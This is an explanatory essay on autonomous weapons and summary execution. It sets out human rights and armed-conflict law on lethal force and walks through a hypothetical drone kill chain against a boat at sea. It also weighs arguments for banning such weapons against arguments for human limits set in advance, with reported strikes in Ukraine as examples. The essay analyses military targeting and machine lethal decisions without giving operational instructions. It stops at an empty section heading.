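# Autonomous Weapons and Summary Execution: Lethal Force at Sea and at Borders

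## What summary execution means and how lethal decisions are handed to machines

A summary execution is a deliberate killing by or for a state without a fair legal process and without the immediate threat to life that could justify it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two overlap when a state lets a machine use lethal force on people who have had no hearing and endanger nobody at that moment, such as a suspected smuggler at sea or a migrant at a border fence. People are now debating these subjects in connection with the US strikes on suspected drug boats, which began in September 2025. Some writers hold that a killing no human decided on is always summary. Others think it depends on the limits people set on the machine, or on the legal authority for the shot.

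### Summary execution, arbitrary killing and due process

The United Nations appointed its first independent expert, or special rapporteur, on summary and arbitrary executions in 1982 but defined neither term. Amos Wako, the first to hold the post, had to supply definitions himself (Luopajärvi, 2001, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*). He used "summary execution" narrowly, for a death that follows from a sentence reached through a procedure that curtailed, distorted or ignored due process. He used "arbitrary execution" for a killing that a government ordered or tolerated without any procedure. The United Nations thesaurus still gives the narrow meaning in its entry *Summary executions*. Under that definition, soldiers who shoot a suspect on sight have not carried out a summary execution, because nobody sentenced the suspect.

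Later rapporteurs stopped making these distinctions. Callamard (2023), in *Overview of the work done by the Special Rapporteur*, found them unclear at best and proposed renaming the post after the "arbitrary deprivation of life", the human rights term for a killing that breaks the legal limits on force. Summary executions, in the wider sense now common, are the deliberate killings within that class. The class also includes unintended deaths, and Callamard gives the example of police who use far more force than they need and kill without meaning to. This is useful when considering machines, because a death can be arbitrary even if no official meant that particular person to die.

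Luopajärvi also quotes the legal scholar Nigel Rodley's definition of extrajudicial killing. It covers any killing outside the judicial process by public officials, or with their consent, except police measures necessary to protect life and acts of armed conflict that comply with the laws of war. Most disputes about a particular killing are about whether it fits one of those exceptions.

Due process means the procedures a state owes a person before punishing them, such as notice of the charge, a chance to answer and an impartial decision. Whether these can come before the use of force depends mostly on time. A coastguard crew can stop a suspected smuggler, search his boat and arrest him, and a court can hear the case months later. If he gets away, the state has lost an arrest and can try again. When a gunman aims a rifle at a hostage, there is no time for a hearing. An officer who shoots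 the gunman is not punishing him, so guilt is not at issue. The law instead requires that the shot be necessary to save a life and that the state investigate afterwards.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty in the field, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interprets that right in *General comment No. 36*. It holds that states that have joined the treaty may carry out a death sentence only under the judgment of a competent, independent court, and may never impose one for drug offences. A state that kills a man for smuggling cocaine therefore punishes him without trial, and with a penalty that a court could not lawfully have imposed for that offence.

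### Two bodies of law

Outside armed conflict, law-enforcement rules apply, based on Article 6 of the Covenant: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Under the Committee's reading, a killing that a country's own law permits can still be arbitrary if it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate, or lacked due process. The Committee also holds that a state's duty under Article 6 covers people abroad whose lives its military activities directly and foreseeably affect. The United States has long rejected this last reading.

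The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set out more detailed rules. Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people only in a short list of situations, all involving a grave danger to life or a danger of serious injury, and only when milder means would not be enough. It allows intentional killing only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Principle 10 requires officers to identify themselves and give a warning, with time to heed it, unless that would be dangerous or plainly pointless. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding. The Principles also apply to soldiers when they exercise police powers.

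In Heyns (2014), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, Callamard's predecessor turned these texts into a set of tests. A killing must pass all of them. There must be a published law that meets international standards. The aim must be to save someone from death or serious injury. Force must be necessary, which means that officers cannot avoid it, they use no more than the aim requires, and the threat is immediate, "a matter of seconds, not hours". Force must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does must be in scale with the harm it prevents. Under this last test, police may not kill a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if he will certainly escape. Heyns applied the same standard to missiles fired from drones, and he treated a Honduran law that let the state shoot down civilian aircraft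 for drug control as a violation of the right to life.

A further test, precaution, concerns how an operation was planned and controlled before anyone fired. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered soldiers who had killed a group of suspected terrorists in the honest but mistaken belief that they were about to set off a bomb. The Court found that the poor control and organisation of the operation violated the right to life, though it did not fault the soldiers for acting on their belief. The same reasoning ought to apply to people who write a weapon's target criteria long before it is used.

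In armed conflict, by contrast, the principle of distinction allows a party to attack enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the party must never direct an attack at other civilians. A fighter is a lawful target because of status or conduct, so the attacker need not wait for an immediate threat or attempt an arrest. Proportionality also has a different meaning in armed conflict. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage, and the death of the fighter himself does not count as part of that harm. Under the principle of precautions, the attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

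In war, summary execution means killing people who may not be attacked because they are no longer taking part in the fighting. *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (2018), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the wounded and sick, the shipwrecked and prisoners of war among those the Geneva Conventions protect for this reason. Anyone who clearly surrenders is also protected.

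The table applies both sets of rules to people who might be aboard one boat.

| Person | Law-enforcement rules | Armed-conflict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect at the helm, unarmed, running for the coast | Officers may chase and arrest him; they may not kill him | Lawful target if he is an enemy fighter; protected if he is a civilian taking no direct part in hostilities |
| Man aiming a rifle at a boarding party | Officers may kill him if nothing less will protect life | Lawful target |
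| Passenger with no part in the crime or the fighting | Officers must direct force only at the attacker | No one may target her; an attack on others that endangers her must pass the proportionality and precautions tests |
| Person who stops and surrenders | Arrest | Capture; no attack |
| Survivor in the water | Rescue | Rescue; no attack |

The answers differ only in the first and third rows, which describe most of the people a patrol is likely to meet. Which column applies depends on whether an armed conflict exists in fact. Human Rights Watch argued in December 2025 that no armed conflict exists between the United States and drug traffickers, while the US government maintains that one does.

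Which body of law applies also affects how much room there is for autonomous weapons. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, argues that the laws of war sometimes permit attacks on a category, which a machine might recognise, whereas human rights law requires a judgment about the particular person and circumstances. She sees some scope for lawful use under the laws of war but extremely little under human rights law, where she would have a person actively engaged in every use of force.

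### One boat, six steps

Militaries call the steps from noticing an object to attacking it a targeting chain, or kill chain: detect, classify, identify, decide, fire and assess. A weapon system has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop" if the system attacks unless a person stops it.

In a hypothetical case, an open boat with three outboard engines is heading north at 40 knots at one in the morning, without lights, 60 nautical miles from land. An unmanned patrol aircraft with radar, a thermal camera and two missiles is circling above.

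Software is good at detection. A program can pick out a small moving echo from wave clutter, track it and check whether any ship's transponder is broadcasting from that spot. An operator can redirect the search or dismiss the track as a false alarm. At this stage nobody is in danger, and the two arrangements look alike.

The next step is classification, which assigns the object to a type. A trained model might use the speed and the thermal image to label it "small fast boat, four people" with a confidence score of 90 per cent. The score measures how closely the object resembles earlier images. Fishermen, fuel smugglers and migrants also travel in small fast boats, and an analyst may ask for another pass from a lower angle before accepting the label. With a person in the loop, the label only queues the boat for someone's attention, but with a person on the loop, it can set an attack in motion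 if the weapon's instructions list small fast boats in this zone as targets.

Identifying the boat means working out who is aboard and what they are doing. Software can trace the boat's track back to a particular beach, compare it with known smuggling routes and intercepted phone signals, and rank the boat against others. A person can ask how good the intelligence is, hail the boat by radio or send a cutter to look. Law-enforcement rules require facts about individuals at this step, but a high rank shows only that the boat fits a pattern. A person in the loop can examine the grounds for an action before approving it. An on-the-loop system acts when the rank passes a threshold, which someone may have set weeks earlier with no particular boat in mind.

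Then a person or a machine must decide whether to fire. That means judging which body of law applies, whether anyone's life is in immediate danger and whether a cutter could reach the boat by dawn. Software can count heat sources, calculate a blast radius and suggest the smaller missile. ABC 17 News reports that engineers can set autonomous weapons to try to avoid civilians, but that experts think no one should ever hand over the judgment of how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The two arrangements differ most at this step, especially when the operator does nothing because she is busy with another screen, the radio link drops or she cannot make up her mind. The aircraft then holds its missile if the operator is in the loop, but fires it if she is on the loop.

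A missile that homes in on the heat of a boat's engines may take twenty seconds to arrive. In that time, the boat may stop and turn on its lights. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, lists both acts as evidence of surrender at sea, along with a white flag and a crew boarding lifeboats. An operator who sees the lights can steer the missile away, however it was launched, if it has a link for that purpose, but software will do so only if its designers foresaw the signal.

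Finally, the aircraft assesses the result. A program can compare images from before and after the strike and detect that the hull has broken in two, with two heat sources beside it. These are shipwrecked people, and neither body of law now allows an attack on them. A person can call for a rescue. If the commander wants to sink the wreckage, an in-the-loop system needs new approval from someone who can see the survivors. An on-the-loop system instructed to attack until the hull sinks will fire again unless its supervisor notices and intervenes in time.

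### Drone, decision-support system, autonomous weapon

Three kinds of technology appear in this chain, and public debate often treats them as one. A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft whose crew flies it, watches through its camera and releases its weapons from elsewhere, so a drone strike may involve as much human decision as a strike from a cockpit. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command uses it. An autonomous weapon carries out the decide and fire steps without a person.

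In a single operation, a crew can fly a drone to a boat that software has recommended and launch a missile that homes in by itself. The weapon is still not autonomous in the sense that matters here, because a person chose the target. The retired US general David Deptula told Task & Purpose in 2026 that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. That distinction is sound, but it becomes less clear when the person approves recommendations too quickly to examine them.

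US policy draws the categories in much the same place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by technical sophistication. A change of settings or orders could therefore make a semi-autonomous aircraft autonomous. An outsider cannot tell from the wreck of a boat, or even from a video of the strike, which mode the aircraft was in. There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes confusion over the term as a critical gap just as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons.

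### Whether machines could, and whether they do

Whether machines could kill people summarily is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and the two call for different evidence. In the crudest sense, machines have long been able to do so. A land mine kills whoever steps on it, with no AI and no decision about that person. It is still disputed whether a far more capable machine could make the distinctions the law requires, and whether its killings would count as summary even if it could.

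Whether machines already carry out summary executions can be established only from particular deaths, not from preparations to use autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons and that senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed developing any. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the US military was still setting up a command for autonomous warfare. These sources show intent and investment but do not identify a victim. To show that a machine has already carried out a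 summary execution, an investigator would need to find a death in which no person chose the target or approved the attack, the victim threatened no one's life at that moment, and no rule of armed conflict made the victim a lawful target.

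## The view that killing without a human decision is always summary

The strictest critics of autonomous weapons hold that a killing is arbitrary if no person chose the target or approved the attack, even if the victim was dangerous or a lawful target in war. "Arbitrary" is their usual term and the broader one, but "summary" also fits their view, because a state that sends out a machine to kill people kills on purpose, even if it cannot say whom it will kill. Kahn (2022), who prefers a different approach, calls the position "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive.

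### The argument and its premises

Heyns brought this position to the United Nations in April 2013, when he reported to the Human Rights Council on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. States debated the subject on 30 May. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, describes that debate as the first on fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

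Heyns began from an assumption he found in most legal and moral codes, that a human being should make any decision to take life. He pointed out that machines call the lines at sporting events but do not try court cases. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, requires parties to apply the principle of humanity. Heyns credited the philosopher Peter Asaro with the argument that if the law implicitly requires a human decision, then a non-human decision to kill is "inherently arbitrary", and so is every death that results. Heyns did not fully adopt that conclusion. He asked states for national moratoria, and he thought autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers.

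Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, based his case on due process. He argued that no law is complete, so judges, juries and lawyers must decide how general rules apply to particular cases. Due process is the right to question the rules and whether they apply to you, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". Replacing these people with software would destroy that right, however accurate the software was. Asaro extended the argument to weapons through the chain of command. A commander may delegate the duty of judging whether force is justified to another responsible human, and must then oversee that person. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate the duty to it.

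Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A killing is lawful only if somebody has assessed this person, in these circumstances.
2. That assessment requires human judgment.
3. An autonomous weapon kills without human judgment about the person it hits.
4. Every killing by an autonomous weapon is therefore arbitrary.

The need for an individual assessment is a legal premise, which Brehm calls a duty under human rights law to individuate the use of force. A state may not decide that officers can shoot a certain kind of person, such as anyone fleeing a high-security prison. Brehm draws on European Court of Human Rights cases about shootings along the buffer zone in Cyprus. They indicate that the authorities had to assess whether lethal force was absolutely necessary even when a person had ignored a warning, seemed to be armed or wore an enemy uniform.

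Brehm's most telling comparison is with the mandatory death penalty, which applies to everyone convicted of certain offences. Courts have rejected such sentences as arbitrary because judges could not weigh the individual's responsibility or any mitigating facts. One court objected that they treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The victims of a weapon that fires on whoever matches a profile have even less protection, because they have not had a trial. She also notes that replacing a guard with a machine takes the guard out of danger, which removes one of the main justifications for killing.

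The premise that the assessment requires human judgment has a technological version and a moral version, and writers often treat them as one. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, relies heavily on the technological version. It assesses autonomous weapons against six obligations and principles: the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination. On the right to life, the difficulty is in applying the tests for lethal force. A machine might misread a tone of voice or a facial expression. It could not talk a suspect into putting down a knife, and it might frighten him into behaviour that it would then classify as a threat. Biased training data could expose some groups to more mistakes, and developers would probably need mass surveillance to collect the data. Victims'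 families might find nobody whom a court could hold liable.

Much of this is forecasting, and Human Rights Watch words it that way, with phrases such as "it seems unlikely". Such forecasts cannot show that killing by machine is always arbitrary, because the technology changes. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Language models can now produce arguments for both sides of a legal dispute. That does not make them fit to judge whether a person at sea may be killed, but it does make it risky to claim that no machine ever will be.

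The moral version of this view does not depend on what machines can do. Asaro distinguishes whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from whether it should, and he would not accept a machine in place of a human however well it performed. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, legal scholars who oppose a ban, had objected that this argument rests on a moral principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law, above all in due process. His reply is persuasive for a killing that punishes a suspect, but weaker for a shot fired to save a hostage, because no hearing comes before such a shot even when a human fires it.

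The remaining premise, that the weapon acts without human judgment, is about the technology and how people use it. Whether it is true depends on what somebody decided before the weapon fired.

### Bullets, missiles and earlier decisions

Someone judges the target before a bullet or missile is fired, and the weapon itself makes no judgment in flight. If a person's judgment can come twenty seconds before the death, it is fair to ask why it cannot come an hour or a month before. Asaro accepts that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences are forerunners of autonomous weapons. Heyns acknowledged that people would remain in a "wider loop", since they would set the weapon's goals, switch it on and, if necessary, switch it off.

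Brehm answers the objection by examining what the earlier judgment covered. In her view, a cruise missile can be lawful if people control the attack and limit where and for how long the missile operates alone. She also discusses a hostage case that Heyns put forward in 2016, in which police program a weapon with facial recognition to shoot a particular hostage-taker when he shows himself too briefly for a human sniper to react. She leaves open the possibility that this would be lawful, provided officers supervise the weapon throughout and can be sure it will hit that man, and not a sibling who looks like him or a hostage he has forced to hold a gun.

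The hostage case means the strict view needs rewording. A machine can choose the moment of a killing without making it arbitrary if a person has judged the victim and the facts have not changed since. The objection then applies to a machine that chooses the victim itself. Asaro can accept this, since he defines autonomous weapons as systems that start using lethal force without a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" by a human. He also wants the person who decides to have enough time, training and information, so merely tapping through a list of targets would not satisfy him.

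This rewording makes the claim that autonomous killing is always arbitrary partly true by definition, because a weapon aimed at an individual whom a person has already judged no longer counts as autonomous. The claim still rules out many weapons, including all those whose instructions describe only a type of person. A planner who writes "adult male, armed, inside this fence" has made a judgment, but not about any particular person.

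### Dignity

If a machine never made a mistake and shot only people whom the law would have allowed a human officer to shoot, the argument from dignity would remain even though doubts about the machine's abilities would disappear. Human Rights Watch states that its concerns about dignity are about how the decision is made and do not depend on errors. On this view, whoever takes a life must understand what a life is worth. A machine is not alive, cannot suffer or feel compassion, and processes its victim as data points.

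Heyns thought that a human being somewhere must make the decision to kill and "internalize" the loss of each life. If it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them, even proof that they would save lives overall. He applied this to enemy fighters as well as civilians. He took seriously the strong reaction of others who had compared using such weapons to exterminating vermin. He used even harsher language about policing, where he called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) identifies that phrase as the most forceful statement of the view.

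This is a moral argument with some support in law. The preamble to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives all the rights in the treaty from human dignity. But Brehm found in 2017 that no rule of international law specifically prohibited or restricted autonomy in weapons, so anyone who relies on dignity has to infer a prohibition from a general principle.

The main objection is that human killers violate dignity too. Soldiers have tortured and raped people, and killed them out of revenge. A high-altitude bomber crew may know nothing about the people below. Heyns conceded that robots would not act out of anger or spite, and would not torture anyone unless programmed to. Human Rights Watch admits that people violate these rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answers that people can also respect them, and can understand and face the consequences when they do not. Heyns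 added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do. These replies identify a real loss, but they compare what people are capable of with what machines would do, and a soldier who is capable of mercy may still shoot a prisoner in a rage.

The argument from dignity depends largely on what dignity means, and *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) discusses differing accounts of it. If dignity forbids treating a person as an object, a weapon that fires on a profile violates it, but so does a human gunner who fires on the same profile. Only the machine violates dignity if dignity requires a human to make the decision to kill, but an argument based on that definition comes close to assuming its conclusion.

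Even a successful dignity argument would not make every killing without a human decision a summary execution. Using a machine to shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage may wrong him, but it is not a summary execution, because the immediate threat to life justifies the shot. The dignity argument is better suited to supporting a ban on the weapons than to classifying the deaths they cause.

*Crimes of dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, argues that autonomous violence dehumanises the people who use the weapons as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make the effect worse. This matters because a government's violence is limited partly by what its own people are willing to do.

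### The power to refuse

A government that wants people killed normally needs other people to do it, and soldiers and police officers can refuse an unlawful order, warn the victims or give evidence later. Heyns feared that states would use autonomous weapons to terrorise their own populations, suppress demonstrations and fight "wars" against drugs. He repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups, and noted concerns about whether they could tell legal orders from illegal ones. Brehm quotes the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who argued that removing the possibility of disobedience also removes the main restraint on armed violence outside the law, "the critical conscience of its agents". As evidence of this restraint, Human Rights Watch cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in combat and found that most men resist it intensely.

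Yet people often obey unlawful orders. East German border guards had orders to "annihilate border violators" and shot people trying to leave the country. As Brehm recounts, Germany later told the UN Human Rights Committee that these orders had left no room for considering proportionality. In effect, the state had told its guards to fire as a machine would, and enough of them obeyed to keep the border deadly.

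The objection weakens the argument without defeating it, because refusal can restrain a government even if it is rare. A ruler who must rely on thousands of guards has to allow for the few who will not shoot, and for those who may testify. Machines reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs. Someone still has to arm and program the weapon, but a technician in a depot may not know whom it will kill. Engineers might build refusal into the machine. Asaro describes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would block attacks prohibited by the laws of war. Such software would restrain a careless soldier better than a murderous government, which could have it changed.

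Unlike the argument about individual assessment, the argument from refusal is about political power, and it cannot show that any particular killing was arbitrary. It is a reason to keep people involved even where a machine would choose its targets lawfully, because the same machine would be available to a later government with other aims.

### How far the argument reaches in policing and in war

The argument is strongest in policing, where the law already requires an individual assessment. People at a protest may push and shove without being violent, or carry gas masks and mock weapons to make a point. In 2016, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN expert on freedom of assembly, wrote that officers must remain "personally in control" of the release of force. Human Rights Watch also quotes the Human Rights Committee, which said in its 2020 comment on peaceful assembly that fully autonomous weapons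 "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

The Committee takes a more conditional position on the right to life in general, holding that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. This could permit their use in a case like the hostage-taker's, but would rarely permit a weapon that hunts smugglers or guards a fence. A machine that fired on an unarmed suspect because his boat matched a profile would kill him arbitrarily, but so would a human pilot who fired for the same reason. The lack of a human decision is therefore not the only thing wrong with such a killing, or even the main one.

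The premise about individual assessment applies differently in war, because the law allows attacks on fighters as members of a category. Brehm accepts that a weapon confined to a small area for a short time could arguably treat anything with the shape and heat signature of an enemy tank as a lawful target. She finds that presumption harder to defend as the area grows, the time lengthens or the target description becomes less specific. She finds it hardest to defend when it covers human bodies, since a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender.

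Asaro uses the test for whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities to show how much judgment the laws of war require. Under the Red Cross's guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause a certain level of harm, would cause it directly and is designed to help one side against the other. Whoever applies this test has to understand the person's intentions and the military situation, because a man carrying a rifle may be joining an attack or defending his family from looters.

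Lawyers disagree about how closely people must supervise an attack. Brehm reports the view of Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti that nobody can settle in advance what will be reasonable in an attack, so people must be able to change the attack as events unfold. Peter Margulies would accept frequent periodic checks, within limits of place and time. Neither position goes as far as that of Asaro, who wants a considered human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force.

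*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on the conduct of hostilities, but argues that dignity requires humans to make decisions between conflicting values. A government that does not share this moral view can reply that the law lets it attack enemy fighters by category, and that its duty is to define the category carefully and limit where and when the weapon may attack.

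## The view that autonomous force is lawful within limits set by people

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a commander makes the human decision behind each killing in advance, by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the kind of target. They hold that the commander is legally responsible for that choice, and that nobody then needs to approve each shot.

### A decision made in advance

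The fullest account of this idea is *Out of the Loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, and the military lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher. They concede to critics that someone has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and how much doubt about a target is too much, and they did not expect software to make such judgments in the foreseeable future. They conclude that people must make them beforehand.

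People first set these limits when they program the weapon and turn a judgment into numbers. In the two lawyers' example, a commander decides that destroying an enemy tank during intense fighting would justify the death of one civilian. The weapon estimates the harm around each tank it finds and holds its fire if the estimate exceeds that limit, without weighing the harm against the military gain itself. The "decisive juncture" comes later, when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must know which values it contains, how accurately it can measure what they refer to, and how quickly conditions in the area are changing. The legal test is then whether the order was reasonable.

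On this account, the longer the weapon operates after it was last programmed, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not foresee, and the harder the order is to defend. For example, planners may have chosen the settings after watching a village's daily routine, which may since have changed.

The US government has made a similar argument at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) starts from the premise that the laws of war impose duties on people and parties to a conflict, not on machines. The most difficult case it considers is a weapon that attacks targets the commander did not know about when activating it, such as a rocket defense system or a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. The commander can respect distinction by intending to hit only military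 targets and using a weapon that does so reliably enough. Proportionality requires estimating the risk to civilians from activating the weapon, and precautions can include warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" in US policy means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control.

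### Why existing law might be enough

Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones in an early report that called for a ban. In 1991, Iraq could lawfully have fired its inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in open desert, but firing them at cities was unlawful. Similarly, he argued, an army could lawfully use an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian against tanks in a remote desert, and a warship could launch one on the high seas far from shipping routes. A user who placed such a weapon beside a road that civilians also use would break the law. He also answered those who rely on the Martens Clause, which he read as a provision for gaps in treaty law. He thought that treaties now left few gaps for it to fill.

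Schmitt's most important argument concerns the duty to choose means that spare civilians. That duty already forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well, with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. Schmitt used the same duty to argue against a ban. If a treaty prohibited an autonomous weapon that would spare more civilians than a human-controlled one, an army could lawfully use the human-controlled weapon, and more civilians would die.

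Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, driven largely by the speed of combat. They wanted states to test each weapon for the setting where it would operate and to develop common standards as the technology matured. Early weapons would not have to weigh lives against military advantage, because designers could give them hard rules, such as never firing without an operator's approval if a person is within a certain distance of the target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argued that critics still define autonomous weapons too broadly and misunderstand what distinction requires.

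These writers argue persuasively that autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal under the laws of war. Their case is harder to make for weapons meant to kill people. Anderson and Waxman's hard rule avoids this difficulty because it would let a weapon sink an uncrewed boat by itself but require a person's approval to attack a crewed one.

### Machines that can hold fire

Ronald Arkin, who proposed the "ethical governor", made the more ambitious claim that machines could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. His first reason, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, was that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure moving in a dark doorway may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, because if the figure turns out to be a gunman, the army loses only a machine. *Out of the Loop* suggests programming weapons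 to hold fire until someone shoots at them, or even to sacrifice themselves to expose an enemy fighter. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) similarly says that robots scouting ahead of a patrol give the troops behind them more time before they must shoot.

Arkin also expected robots to have better sensors, combine information faster and be free of anger and fear. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort new information to fit what they already believe. He thought this had contributed to the destruction of an Iranian airliner by the US warship *Vincennes* in 1988. Schmitt points out that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

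Arkin cited a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq as evidence of how low the human standard can be. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

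These figures are a good reason not to compare machines with an ideal soldier, but they do not show that a machine would do better. Arkin's list of unsolved problems included telling combatants from noncombatants. The robot's caution is also a setting that a commander can change from waiting for the first shot to firing at the first movement, and the robot will then fire without the hesitation that some soldiers would feel. In a later exchange, Arkin wrote that he did not favour lethal autonomous weapons and hoped nobody would ever need them, but that he found the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

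### Two hours, one area, only vessels that have fired

Suppose a navy at war fears a night attack by small boats. Its commander sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of sea ten nautical miles across from two until four in the morning. The drone may attack only vessels that have fired on the fleet.

| Legal question | What the commander can settle before launch | What may be unknown or change by the time of the attack |
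|---|---|---|
| Do armed-conflict rules apply? | Whether a war exists at launch | A ceasefire may start at three |
| Is the vessel a lawful target? | The rule that the fleet may attack enemy boats that fire on it | The flash may come from a distress flare, or from a fisherman shooting at pirates |
| Are the people aboard lawful targets? | The rule that civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting | They may have stopped fighting, or the boat may carry captives |
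| Would harm to civilians be excessive? | A small warhead, a limit on expected deaths, an area away from shipping lanes | A ferry may drift into the area |
| Has anyone surrendered or been shipwrecked? | A list of signals that should stop an attack | The crew may use a signal that is not on the list |

The commander can settle the general rules and many of the risks in advance, but the drone has to find the facts that determine whether a rule applies to a particular boat.

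The past tense of "have fired" is another weakness in the instruction. The condition is stricter than the law requires for enemy warships, which are lawful targets whether or not they have fired, and too loose for civilians who have stopped firing. A fisherman who shoots at the fleet at ten past two may have thrown his rifle overboard and be hauling in his nets by ten to four. He has then regained his protection from attack, but his boat still meets the drone's condition. The commander could change the instruction to "vessels that are firing", which would solve most of this problem and make the drone close to a defensive system, although it would still have to recognise surrender.

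Anderson and Waxman predicted that somebody would build and sell a cruder version of this weapon for urban combat. It would target whoever was firing and might be unable to take account of civilians nearby. They thought the United States and its allies would consider it illegal.

### Missiles, warships and people

Limits set in advance work best when the target's status cannot change. An incoming missile has no crew who could surrender or prove to be civilians, and defenders have only seconds to react. This is why defensive systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome attract less criticism. A warship is a slightly harder case because its crew can surrender, but it is large, distinctive and often far from civilians.

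When the targets are people, much more depends on their conduct. Even Schmitt held that an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish fighters from civilians. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes how ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed this way. People chose the area and software identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". On Schmitt's account, the attack could have been lawful if the only people in the field were Russian soldiers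 who were still fighting. But Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones would also have killed soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

The other attack killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, Russian developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and the operators had no control over them in flight. One drone miscalculated its path to canisters near a petrol station and exploded beside people who were running for shelter. "Summary execution" is the wrong term for their deaths because the drone missed its target and software had not selected them. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. A defender of autonomy can agree, since the fault lies in an instruction that people wrote beforehand, and existing law already covers those people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz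 instead argues that laws written for human decisions are inadequate for machines that respond to their surroundings in ways nobody chose.

### A firefight in Afghanistan

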